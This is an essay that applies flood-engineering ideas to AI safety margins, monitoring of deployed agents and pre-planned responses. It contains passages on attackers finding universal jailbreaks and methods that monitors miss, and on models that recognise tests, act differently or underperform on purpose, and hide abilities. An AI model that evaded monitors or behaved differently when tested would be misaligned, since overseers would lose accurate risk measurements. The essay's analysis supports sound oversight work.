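Shetty and Ghosh recommend upgrading existing electrical substations in phases. The owner starts with portable barriers and pumps, then improves drainage and erosion protection, and later regrades the site and raises the equipment. Shetty and Ghosh argue that floodwalls and raised platforms are often expensive and hard to adapt, and that a substation usually has to stay in service during the work. They expect the phased approach to cost less over a substation's lifetime, though the saving would depend on the site.

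The AI equivalent of building high is to launch the agent with strict limits on its tools and customers. The equivalent of a wide base is to build and test a stricter monitor before launch, leave it off, and switch it on when the risk rises. This burdens customers less at first, and because the monitor already exists, the developer can put it in place in days instead of months. It is a poor choice if the developer expects to need the monitor within weeks. It cannot work for an open-weight model, because anyone can run a copy without the monitor, so the whole margin has to be in place on the day of release.

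### The margin in the EU Code

Under Measure 4.1 of the EU Code, Samwald and colleagues list three sources of change and error that a company's safety margin must take into account:

- the sources of the risk, for example if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example if testers did not draw out all the model could do, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
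- the safeguards, which people or the model might get around, switch off or undermine.

These match three of the four parts in the table above. Lead time is missing, although the duty to act on risks that will soon become unacceptable partly makes up for it.

Companies can use the past accuracy of their predictions to size the second item. OpenAI's simulated deployments, for example, generally predicted rates of ordinary misbehaviour to within a factor of two to five. A company using such predictions could start with a margin of a factor of five and reduce it as its predictions became more accurate. It would need a larger margin for severe incidents, because no one has observed enough of them to check the forecasts.

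The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but sets no minimum size. However, a company must give details of its margins in the report it sends to the AI Office. The same report must describe the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how the capabilities of future versions may differ. An official could therefore compare the margin for growth with the growth the company is planning.

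### Google DeepMind's safety buffer

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the policy for Google DeepMind's models. Version 3.1 appeared in April and was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The policy defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each level and calls the distance between them a safety buffer.

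Google's design is sensible. It tries to test models with the scaffolds and computing power that people will probably use, which reduces the error from weak elicitation. Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up. When it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it can also consider later capability gains and the chance that someone will circumvent or disable the safeguards, much as the EU Code requires.

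But the policy describes the buffer's size only as "marginally earlier" and sets no fixed time that it must last. Under the 2024 version, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Under the current version, it fully assesses a new frontier model before the first external release. It repeats this assessment for later versions only if they have gained enough capability to undermine the earlier argument for safety. Lighter checks after each round of further training help catch changes in the model, but a customer's better scaffold would not trigger one.

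Google can also move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Correcting a threshold that triggers too early may be right, but the people correcting it already know which answer would let the release go ahead. It would be safer to write down beforehand what evidence would justify a move. This matters now because ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

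### Most companies lack the inputs

A developer can't calculate how much growth to allow for until it has decided when it will test again. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%.

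Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on how often they commit to testing their models. Seven also scored 10% or less on allowing for later enhancements, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, and none scored above 50%. Ten had almost no provisions for tracking outside changes, such as attackers' growing skill or the falling cost of getting more out of a model. No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

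Some companies did much better on frequency. Anthropic got full marks for limiting both the time and the growth in computing power between tests, and the South Korean company Naver got 90% for promising a test every three months or whenever performance grew sixfold. Anthropic has since replaced the version that earned full marks.

The scores are based on documents, so a company with careful private practices could score badly and one that breaks its promises could score well. Stelling and colleagues also deliberately chose a demanding standard. Even so, an outside reviewer still can't check a company's margin without knowing its test interval.

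### Calculating a margin

For a capability that grows at a steady rate, the margin is

2^((months between reviews + months of lead time) / doubling time in months) × allowance for weak elicitation.

Suppose the agent's dangerous capability and its risk both double every four months. If reviews are six months apart and a new safeguard takes two months to put in place, the capability doubles twice before the safeguard is in force, so the margin needs to be a factor of four. If testers may have drawn out only two-thirds of what the agent can do, its real capability may be 1.5 times the measured one, and the margin rises to a factor of six. If the capability doubles every two months instead, it doubles four times in the same eight months, and the margin becomes 16 × 1.5, or a factor of 24.

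To convert the safety margin into a test result, the developer needs a threshold with units. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies to adapt, has one for cyberattacks. A model reaches it when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. With a margin of six, the developer would have to act once the agent could solve challenges that take an expert 80 minutes, or 20 minutes with a margin of 24.

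The next table shows the margin for different review intervals, always with two months of lead time and the same allowance for weak elicitation. The doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months are AISI's successive estimates for cyber tasks.

| Capability doubles every | Review every six months | Review every three months | Review every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 4.7 months | 4.9 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
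| 4 months | 6 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 months | 24 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

A developer that had relied on AISI's first estimate and set a margin of three for six-monthly reviews would have needed a margin of nearly five by its next review. Frequent reviews reduce the margin needed and also protect against such surprises, because an error in the estimated growth rate has less time to compound.

Shortening the lead time by a month reduces the required margin as much as shortening the review interval by a month, and it may be cheaper if the developer can prepare a safeguard in advance. A developer that moves to monthly reviews may also have to raise its allowance for weak elicitation, because rushed tests can miss more of what a model can do.

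The formula doesn't account for safeguards weakening, because METR's threshold concerns what the model can do without them. A safety case that relies on safeguards needs a separate allowance for this. For example, the agent's monitor misses one dangerous action in 100. If the developer thinks attackers could double the miss rate before the next review, the monthly chance of a severe incident could also double. That chance would then have to be about 0.052% at the start of a six-month approval, instead of 0.104%.

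### Objections to large margins

Safety margins can multiply without anyone intending it. For example, testers might round their result up, risk analysts might take the top of their range, and managers might halve the limit to be safe. Suppose an estimate has three independent sources of error, and each has a one-in-20 chance of making the true figure more than twice as high. Allowing a factor of two for each source gives a combined factor of eight. But all three errors are unlikely to be that bad together. If they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 3.3 gives the same one-in-20 protection, and the chance that the true figure is more than eight times the estimate is only about one in 460.

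This is a good argument against adding caution at every step. Everyone should pass on their best estimate and its uncertainty, and the reviewer should apply one margin at the end. The argument doesn't justify cutting the factor of four for growth, because the developer expects that growth. The smaller figure of 3.3 also depends on the errors being independent. A new scaffold could both reveal abilities the testers had missed and help attackers get past the monitor, in which case the errors would add up much as the cautious reviewer feared.

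Large margins can also keep useful systems off the market. A developer that had to act once a model could complete 20-minute hacking tasks would have to treat almost any competent programming agent as dangerous. The best models would require action even without a margin, since their results on AISI's 20-hour network show that they are past the eight-hour level. Delay can also harm safety, because defenders use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses. Google cites the prospect of automated cyber-defence as one reason it does not recommend stricter security for models that reach its critical level for cyberattacks.

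These drawbacks are serious if crossing the margin means a ban, but it can instead lead to a milder response, such as adding a monitor, limiting access to known customers or testing more often. Under Google's policy, an alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. A developer can also justify a smaller margin by reviewing more often. With a two-month doubling time, moving from six-monthly to monthly reviews cuts the margin from 24 to 4.2. If even the smaller margin would block something valuable, the decision-makers can openly accept a thinner one and record what they expect to gain from it.

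The remaining objection is that a factor of six looks measured when it came from two guesses and a formula. Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical thresholds partly for this reason. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accept that the data are poor but want developers to set "good, not perfect" thresholds anyway, with margins for the uncertainty. They have the better case here, because a developer with no explicit margin still assumes some rate of growth that nobody else can see.

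A developer can avoid most of the false precision by rounding the factor and publishing the assumptions behind it. If the developer can't tell whether the capability doubles every four months or every two, it should report a margin of 6 to 24 rather than a single number in between. A range that wide does little to help set a threshold, but it is a strong reason to review the agent more often.

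## Monitor between reviews and fix the responses in advance

Under a six-month approval, the agent's risk can grow 2.8-fold before anyone has to assess it again, and more if the forecast was wrong. A developer can watch for severe incidents in the meantime, but can learn very little from seeing none.

### What six quiet months prove

If the monthly chance of a severe incident is a constant p, the chance of six months without one is (1 − p)^6. This falls to 5% when p is 39%. Six months without an incident therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only monthly rates above 39%, almost 400 times the agent's rate at approval. Ruling out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 250 years without an incident.

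Quiet months also don't show how fast the risk is growing. The agent has a 99.0% chance of getting through six months without an incident if its risk doubles every four months, and a 98.3% chance if it doubles every two. Someone who initially thought the two growth rates equally likely would give the slower one a 50.2% chance after six quiet months. Conservative Bayesian methods support stronger conclusions from a clean record, but they need prior confidence and many tasks that carry the same risk.

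### Counting blocked attempts

Precursors are much more frequent than severe incidents. Suppose that, at the time of approval, the agent's safeguards block 20 attempts a month. The monitor stops ten dangerous actions, and the agent refuses ten malicious requests. If the monthly chance of a severe incident is 0.1%, there are on average 20,000 blocked attempts for each severe incident. As long as this ratio stays the same, the developer can track the risk by counting blocked attempts.

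The count will vary by chance. If attempts are independent and average 20 a month, an alarm set to go off at 32 or more in a month has a 0.8% chance of a false alarm each month, according to the Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events). The table shows what happens if the number of attempts and the risk both double every four months.

| Month | Expected blocked attempts | Chance of an alarm that month | Chance of an alarm by the end of that month |
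|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 26 | 14% | 16% |
| 3 | 31 | 44% | 53% |
| 4 | 37 | 80% | 91% |

The alarm will probably go off by the end of the third month, when the total chance of a severe incident so far is about 0.4%.

This alarm tests whether the rate is still 20. A reviewer who has allowed for growth needs a second alarm that compares each month's count with the forecast. In the third month, when the forecast is 31, that alarm would be set at 46. If the risk is doubling every two months, the expected count is 48, and the alarm has about a 60% chance of going off that month.

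Both alarms depend on the attempts being independent. If every attacker makes four attempts, the 20 attempts come from about five people, and the chance of a false alarm at 32 attempts rises from 0.8% to 13%. Counting attackers instead of attempts avoids this problem, as far as the developer can tell attackers apart. The developer should also record attempts per million tasks, because a rise caused by more customers needs a different response from a rise caused by each task becoming more dangerous.

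### Keeping false alarms rare

A 0.8% chance of a false alarm each month adds up to about 25% over three years. A developer that tracked 30 unrelated precursors this way would, each month, have a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. Staff who see too many false alarms may start to see them as normal, as the inspectors at Oroville did with the flows from the drains.

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum chart in 1954 to detect small but lasting changes. Each month, the developer adds the count to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, but never lets the total fall below zero. With an allowance of 23 and an alarm at a total of 12, the chart gives a false alarm roughly once every ten years, about as often as the simple alarm at 32. If the rate rises to 26 a month and stays there, the chart detects the increase in about five months on average, compared with seven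 for the simple alarm. If the rate instead doubles every four months, the two methods detect it about equally fast.

A cumulative-sum chart rarely raises a false alarm, but it will raise one if it runs for long enough. Newer methods limit the chance of ever raising one. One way is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, against the claim that the rate is still 20. The developer raises the alarm if the gambler's money reaches $100. If the claim is true, the chance of that ever happening is at most 1%.

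For a bet that the rate has risen to 30, the money is multiplied each month by

e^(−10) × 1.5^x,

where x is that month's count. This is how many times more likely the count would be at a rate of 30 than at a rate of 20. If the counts are 22, 26, 31 and 37, the gambler has $0.34 after one month, $0.58 after two, $7.60 after three and about $1,130 after four. The alarm goes off in the fourth month, probably a little later than the simple one, in exchange for the permanent limit on false alarms.

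The gambler loses money while nothing is wrong. After a year of ordinary counts, less than a billionth of the dollar is left, and a new rise could go unnoticed for months. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) says a monitor should limit false alarms however long it runs and detect a change quickly whenever it comes. The developer can detect changes sooner by holding back part of the dollar and starting a small new bet every month.

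### Monitoring when the true answers arrive late

A confidence sequence uses similar mathematics to estimate a rate. It gives a new range after every observation, with a stated chance, such as 99%, that all the ranges contain the true value at the time they were calculated. An ordinary 99% confidence interval doesn't have this property, so someone who recalculated it every day would eventually get a range that missed the true value.

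*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence sequences to check whether a model's error rate has risen since release. The monitor raises an alarm when the low end of the confidence range for the average error since release exceeds a high estimate of the original error plus a tolerance. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses a similar comparison to signal that a model may need to be taken offline and retrained.

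These methods need true labels (confirmed judgements of whether each output was right or wrong), and people can supply only a few. Zhang and colleagues therefore use another model to label a large sample, then correct its bias with a small set of human labels. Suppose the labelling model finds errors in 3% of 10,000 tasks. On 200 other tasks, it finds errors in 4% and people find errors in 6%. The corrected estimate is 3% plus the 2-point difference, or 5%. This estimate is right on average however poor the labelling model is, though a poor model widens the range of uncertainty around it. In tests on image classification, language models and telecommunications, the method detected harmful changes sooner than methods that used only human labels or no human labels.

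When a risk is growing, its main weakness is that it tracks the average since release. Suppose a model has a 1% error rate for two years, the rate then jumps to 3%, and the developer tolerates an average of 2%. The average takes another two years to reach 2%, even with perfect data. The developer should restart the average at each approval, or run a separate test on data from recent months.

Conformal test martingales apply the gambler's approach without true labels, using a score the system already produces, such as a safety filter's rating of how dangerous each request looks. The monitor ranks each new score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the gambler gains only when unusual ranks keep appearing.

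But each new score joins the pool used to judge later ones, so after a change the new scores gradually start to look normal. This is a serious flaw when risk grows slowly, since each month differs only a little from the last. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proposes a replacement that keeps the limit on false alarms, though how quickly it detects a change still depends on the betting strategy. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for harmful ones. A developer using it would need to check that it doesn't adapt to a slow rise in attacks.

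*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests such monitors on safety classifiers, the filters that judge whether text is harmful. Leong points out that a filter's accuracy could fall from 95% to 80% without producing any error message, and that checks against true labels might reveal the drop only days or weeks later. Leong ran four classifiers on streams of text that changed in one of five ways, and compared their most recent scores with a fixed set from before the change. This detected 87% of the changes. When the monitor looked at the last 100 scores, detection took about 40 inputs on average.

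The changes were unusually easy to detect, because most of the new text was harmful and the original text was harmless. Leong also measured whether the monitor detected a change in the scores, which doesn't show that the classifier had become less accurate. On mixed traffic like that of a real product, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the monitor. An automatic correction meant to take over after an alarm often failed, so a developer still needs people and a plan for responding to alarms.

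A monitor of this kind could detect the arrival of a new group of customers. It could not detect a rise in dangerous actions from 10 to 20 per million tasks, because the overall pattern of scores would hardly change. To detect that rise, the agent's developer has to count the rare events directly, and late labels delay that too. If staff take a month to confirm which blocked attempts were genuine, an alarm due at the end of the third month comes at the end of the fourth, by which time the agent's monthly risk has doubled since approval.

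### When attackers change their method

The blocked-attempt count measures risk only while the safeguards catch a steady share of attempts. The agent takes ten dangerous actions a month. The monitor misses one in 100 of them, and one in 100 of the missed actions causes a severe incident. Suppose attackers find a method that the monitor misses half the time, and half of the dangerous actions come from it. The monitor then misses about 2.5 dangerous actions a month instead of 0.1, and the monthly chance of a severe incident rises from 0.1% to about 2.5%. But the expected number of blocked attempts falls only from 20 to between 17 and 18. Even without the new method, the count is 17 or lower in about three months out of ten, so the drop would not stand out.

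The count can mislead in the other direction as well. If the developer improves the monitor, it blocks more attempts while the risk falls.

A developer can measure the monitor's miss rate by staging its own attacks. These need to include new methods, because old ones would show only that the monitor still catches 99% of what it was built to catch. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary tasks would help very little, because with 2.5 missed actions in a million tasks, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 2.5% chance of including one. Staff would do better to follow up complaints from victims, search for methods that attackers discuss in public, and recheck old logs whenever they learn of a new method.

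### A live measure for each claim

Makers of automated vehicles connect live data to their safety cases through safety performance indicators, described in the American standard UL 4600. Each indicator is tied to a particular claim and has a threshold beyond which that claim no longer holds. For the claim that a car leaves cyclists enough room, the indicator might be how often the car passes within a set distance of a cyclist. If that happens more often than the safety case allows, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt, and the maker has to fix the car or revise the argument.

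The same approach for the agent might look like this, using the invented estimates behind its 0.1% starting rate.

| Claim | Live measure | The claim is in doubt if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes a dangerous action in at most 1 in 100,000 tasks | Dangerous actions found in each million tasks | there are 19 or more |
| The monitor misses at most 1 in 100 dangerous actions | 500 staged attempts a month | it misses 12 or more |
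| Customers use the agent no more than forecast | Tasks in the developer's logs | the month's total exceeds the forecast |
| At most 1 in 100 missed actions causes a severe incident | None | experts revise their estimate |

If the first two claims were exactly true, chance alone would produce results this bad in less than 1% of months. The last claim has no useful indicator because the monitor is expected to miss only one dangerous action every ten months. The developer has to record that gap and have experts look at the estimate again at each re-certification.

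Developers need to set up these measures before launch, because they often can't recover the data later. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and both report 94% accuracy. One randomised its rollout, which allows a fair comparison with earlier care, and it records every case in which a doctor overrules the system. Only this hospital can defend its decision to keep using the system, because the other has just the accuracy figure.

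### What the EU Code requires companies to watch

Measure 3.5 of the EU Code requires companies to keep gathering information about a model after release. They use this information to judge whether the risk might have become unacceptable and whether their report to the AI Office needs an update. Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods, including incident forms, rewards for people who report flaws, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums and known malware. Companies must take the list into account but may choose other methods.

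The measure also requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The company must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These evaluators could find a new attack that is missing from the company's own count.

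However, Measure 3.5 doesn't say how often a company must check, which numbers should cause concern or how fast it must respond. A company could collect plenty of feedback without ever deciding what would trigger a response. It must monitor the model in its own products, but the duty is less clear for products that other firms build on the model. Records should start early because, as the Code notes, the information behind a serious incident is often scattered or overwritten by the time the company learns of it.

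### The Thames Estuary plan

An alarm is of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. Flood planners increasingly use adaptive pathways, in which they choose a series of possible actions in advance, along with the condition that starts each one and the time it needs. The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency and its partners first published in 2012. It covers London, where the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, works with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments to protect 1.42 million people.

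Under the plan, officials monitor ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, they review the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. The heights of future walls are fixed, and if the forecast changes, only the deadlines for reaching those heights move.

One of the plan's limits is an average of 50 barrier closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream let higher tides pass safely, so the barrier closes less often. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) found that the sea at Southend had risen by about 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with 1.4 a year since 1911. But it found no statistically significant rise in closures, which numbered five or fewer in most years and 50 in one.

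The closure count also mixes causes. Carbon Brief reports that of the 43 closures in 2013–14 up to 18 February, 38 were for high river flow and five were for tides. The total would have badly misled anyone using it to track sea level, just as a count that combined refused requests with dangerous actions would mislead a developer. The plan proposes to stop using the barrier for river floods in west London by 2035, which would reduce closures even if sea level did not change.

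The plan's ten-year review led to several changes, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*:

| | 2012 plan | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls upstream of the barrier by | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose what will replace or upgrade the barrier by | 2050 | 2040 |
| Time allowed to plan the downstream walls | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
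| Long-term options for the barrier | Two favourites | All options open |

The last three changes were made partly because the sea was rising faster, but also because officials had underestimated how long the work takes to plan and approve, and because a new economic study had brought the costs and benefits of the options closer together. A developer's reviews should likewise check both how fast the risk grew and how long its safeguards actually took to build.

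Keeping options open costs money. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, including upgrading the present barrier and building a new one further downstream. Until officials choose, they need to secure land for all seven.

Even the revised dates may be too late. The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that officials have told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of 2070, because it closes more often than they expected. A new one could take up to 30 years to build. If it does, work would have to begin by 2030 to finish by 2060, yet the deadline for choosing an option is 2040. The agency published a summary of its latest five-yearly review in August 2026 (*Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)*, 2023). These reviews give officials a chance to correct the deadline, but they can't recover lead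 time that has already passed.

### A pathway for the agent

The agent's developer can prepare a similar plan on a scale of months. Suppose, using invented figures, that the reviewer caps the agent's monthly risk at 0.2%, which corresponds to 40 blocked attempts a month. If a new safeguard takes two months to build and the risk grows by a factor of about 1.4 in that time, the developer must start building it when blocked attempts reach about 28 a month (40 divided by 1.4).

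| Condition | Response | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 blocked attempts in a month | Accept no new customers and start building the next safeguard | One day for the pause, two months for the safeguard |
| 32 in a month | Switch on the stricter monitor built before launch, and limit the riskiest tools to vetted customers | Three days |
| 40 in a month, or 12 misses in 500 staged attempts | Cut the agent's tasks to a third | One day |
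| A severe incident, or a near miss that nobody can explain | Suspend the agent for all customers | One hour |
| No proven repair within 30 days of a suspension | Withdraw the agent permanently | None, since it is already off |

Random variation alone would take the count to 28 in about one month in 20. That would be too many false alarms for a suspension but is acceptable for a short pause on new customers. Responses that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse should start on weak evidence, while more disruptive ones need stronger evidence or a more serious event. The table includes misses in staged attempts because a new method of attack could raise the risk without raising the count.

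The developer also has to set the conditions for ending each restriction in advance. It could require two months below 28, a known cause for the rise, and a new round of staged attacks. Otherwise, the people who want the restriction lifted will choose the conditions while customers are complaining. Someone who isn't responsible for the agent's sales should have the authority to carry out each step.

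Customers may depend on the agent by then, much as people depended on the lake behind Edenville Dam. The developer can keep an older, safer version ready, state in its contracts that it may suspend the agent, and practise switching customers to the older version. It can also measure the lead time during a practice run. If a suspension planned for one hour takes two days, the developer must change the condition for suspension so that it is met earlier, or make the switch faster.

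The EU Code already provides for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. It also gives staged access as an example of a safeguard, where a company starts with vetted users and admits more as monitoring results come in. The Code leaves each company to set its own conditions and lead times.

### What remains once the weights are public

Most of the responses in the pathway stop working once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Other people can then remove the safeguards and keep their copies after the developer withdraws the agent. The developer can also no longer count their blocked attempts. It can still restrict its own hosted service, but attackers can use the copies instead.

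The developer can still reduce the harm from copies already in circulation, even without control over them. It can search public forums and malware for signs of misuse, warn likely targets, help defenders repair the weaknesses that the model exploits, and withhold the next version.

The important decision therefore comes before release. Samwald and colleagues suggest that a developer might at first offer a model only through its own service. It can then count precursors, test the safeguards and see how attackers adapt. A quiet trial is weak evidence, for the same reason as six quiet months, and it reveals little about what people could do after removing the safeguards. Before publishing the weights, the developer should ask what it would do if the agent later met the conditions for suspension. If the only adequate response would be to switch the agent off, the developer should keep the weights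 private.

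## Judge which flood-engineering methods carry over to AI

An adaptive pathway works for an AI agent only while the developer hosts the agent. Each of the other borrowed methods also depends on a condition that holds for rivers but may not hold for AI.

### Attackers adapt to defences

People respond to levees, although a river doesn't search for a levee's weakest part. *Managing extremes in the Anthropocene* (2025), a review of research on floods and other extremes, points out that flood defences give a false sense of security, which encourages building on risky land. Such building mostly increases the damage a flood does.

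Attackers change the probability itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes tests in which staff acting as attackers found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system tested. Getting past one model's safeguards against biological misuse took an expert ten minutes. For a model released six months later, it took more than seven hours.

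That is real progress, but the ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the testers had to invent the longer attack. If someone published the new method, other attackers might need only minutes to use it until the developer fixed the flaw. So hours of expert effort are a much less dependable measure of protection than the height of a levee. The institute also found that models' general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks, so a developer can't assume that its next model will be better defended.

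Because attackers adapt, any method that projects past attacks forward is less reliable, including the count of blocked attempts and the allowance for weakening safeguards. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that passing a certification test does not limit what an adaptive attacker does afterwards, though continued monitoring can if someone has the power to revoke the approval. Developers should therefore start a review whenever a new jailbreak is published, in addition to running their regular staged attacks.

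### Developers cause much of the change

The owner of a dam has almost no effect on the climate, but the AI developer that writes a safety case also causes much of the growth in risk, because it trains the next version, adds tools and decides how many customers to accept. Instead of forecasting the changes it controls, the developer can promise not to make them during the approval period, or delay each one until it has new evidence. If the number of tasks the invented agent does and the danger of each task both double every eight months, keeping the number of tasks constant would cut the monthly risk after six months from 0.28% to 0.17%.

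The same company chooses what growth to assume and can rewrite its own limits. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI developers with the organisations behind the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters. It treats companies' revisions of their safety policies as a possible sign that they are coming to accept more danger as normal. It also acknowledges that the revisions could reflect learning under difficult conditions, and that people in AI safety are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. Even without proof that standards are slipping, the analogy is a good reason to have an outsider choose the growth scenarios.

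For a company that builds its product on another developer's model, much of the change does come from outside, as it does for a river authority. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that suppliers can update a model without notice, which undermines the customer's evidence. Customers could build on a safety case for the model itself, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reports that developers don't currently provide one. Customers should at least negotiate advance notice of updates, or the right to stay on the version they tested.

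### Short records and little theory

AISI began testing frontier models in November 2023, so its report draws on only two years of results, from more than 30 systems. That record is still four times as long as a six-month approval, while an engineer who uses fifty years of records to design a levee for the next century has a record only half as long as the period it must cover. But AI changes far more during the record. A risk that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, so the oldest results are a poor guide to present systems. The trend is also unstable, and recent models have exceeded AISI's earlier trend estimates for cyber tasks.

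Hydrologists also have better theory. They understand how rain, soil and slope produce a flood, while AI developers, as Touzet and colleagues point out, have no first-principles account of how their models work. The gap is smaller in practice. *Managing extremes in the Anthropocene* criticizes flood statisticians for often leaving out the physical causes and estimating a 100-year or 200-year flood from a few decades of records.

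The physical causes of floods matter because they help determine how quickly very large floods become rarer as their size increases, and therefore how much a change in conditions alters the odds. In an illustration from the review, a 100-year flood becomes a 50-year flood on a river where extreme floods become rarer slowly with size, but a 5-year flood where they become rarer quickly. Knowledge of a river's storms and soils can suggest which case applies, but nobody has comparable knowledge of AI incidents.

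The lack of a long record is a serious problem for long trend lines and for distributions fitted to rare events. Scenarios, constants refitted to recent data, and risk models that split a harm into steps depend less on such a record. One advantage for AI reviewers is that they can check a six-month forecast six months later.

### Models that recognise a test

Measuring a river doesn't change how it behaves. But some AI models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues.

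The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were underperforming on purpose. It found no model reasoning about doing so, though the search could have missed a model that underperformed without spelling out its reasoning. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. Models can hide an ability when instructed to, and the institute's methods for detecting this were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task.

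Suppose the agent takes a dangerous action in one real task in 100,000, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the developer will measure a rate of one in a million and estimate the monthly risk at 0.01% instead of 0.1%. More tests of the same kind would make the wrong figure more precise. A safety margin based on how much earlier results changed might not help, because the earlier tests may have had the same bias.

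Inability arguments and capability thresholds are weakened most, because both depend on what a model does in tests. A developer can build tests from real conversations, as OpenAI did in its simulated deployments, and compare the results with the model's behaviour in actual use. The developer can also check the model's internal activity for signs that the model has recognised a test. If doubt remains, the safety case should rely on safeguards that would work even if the model had the dangerous ability.

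### Copies and monitors that fail together

A single storm can flood many towns, so flood engineers are familiar with failures that share a cause. Copies of an AI model have even more in common than neighbouring levees. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one malicious prompt or unusual situation can make every agent built on the same model fail at once. Because the agents agree, their wrong answers may look more reliable.

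Using models from several companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though some answers may have leaked into the training data. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more closely correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company.

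Software shows a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. The versions often shared failures, as versions written by human programmers had in a classic experiment decades earlier.

Even a weak correlation matters. If two monitors each miss a share p of dangerous actions, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

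p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If each monitor misses 1% of actions (p = 0.01) and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss the same action one time in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.1, this happens about one time in 900, or 11 times as often.

Reviewers therefore can't simply multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards, or treat a million tasks as a million independent tests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers can overstate how diverse a set of models is, and that audits should measure the models' behaviour instead. The developer could run the same staged attacks against all the agent's monitors and record how often they all fail on the same attack. A fixed rule, such as a limit on payments, may add more protection than a second language model.

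### Withdrawing a model

A developer can switch off a hosted AI model within an hour, whereas Edenville Dam still held back a lake after its owner lost the licence. The developer therefore has less need than a levee builder to protect against the worst scenario in advance, although switching off a model doesn't undo harm it has already caused.

Developers lose this advantage when they publish the weights. Even withdrawing a hosted model may only delay misuse, because open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. The institute's report calls the time between defenders learning of or anticipating a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it the "adaptation buffer". If hospitals need a year to repair software that a new model can break into, and the buffer is only a few months, restricting the hosted model won't be enough.

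### How far water engineering has changed

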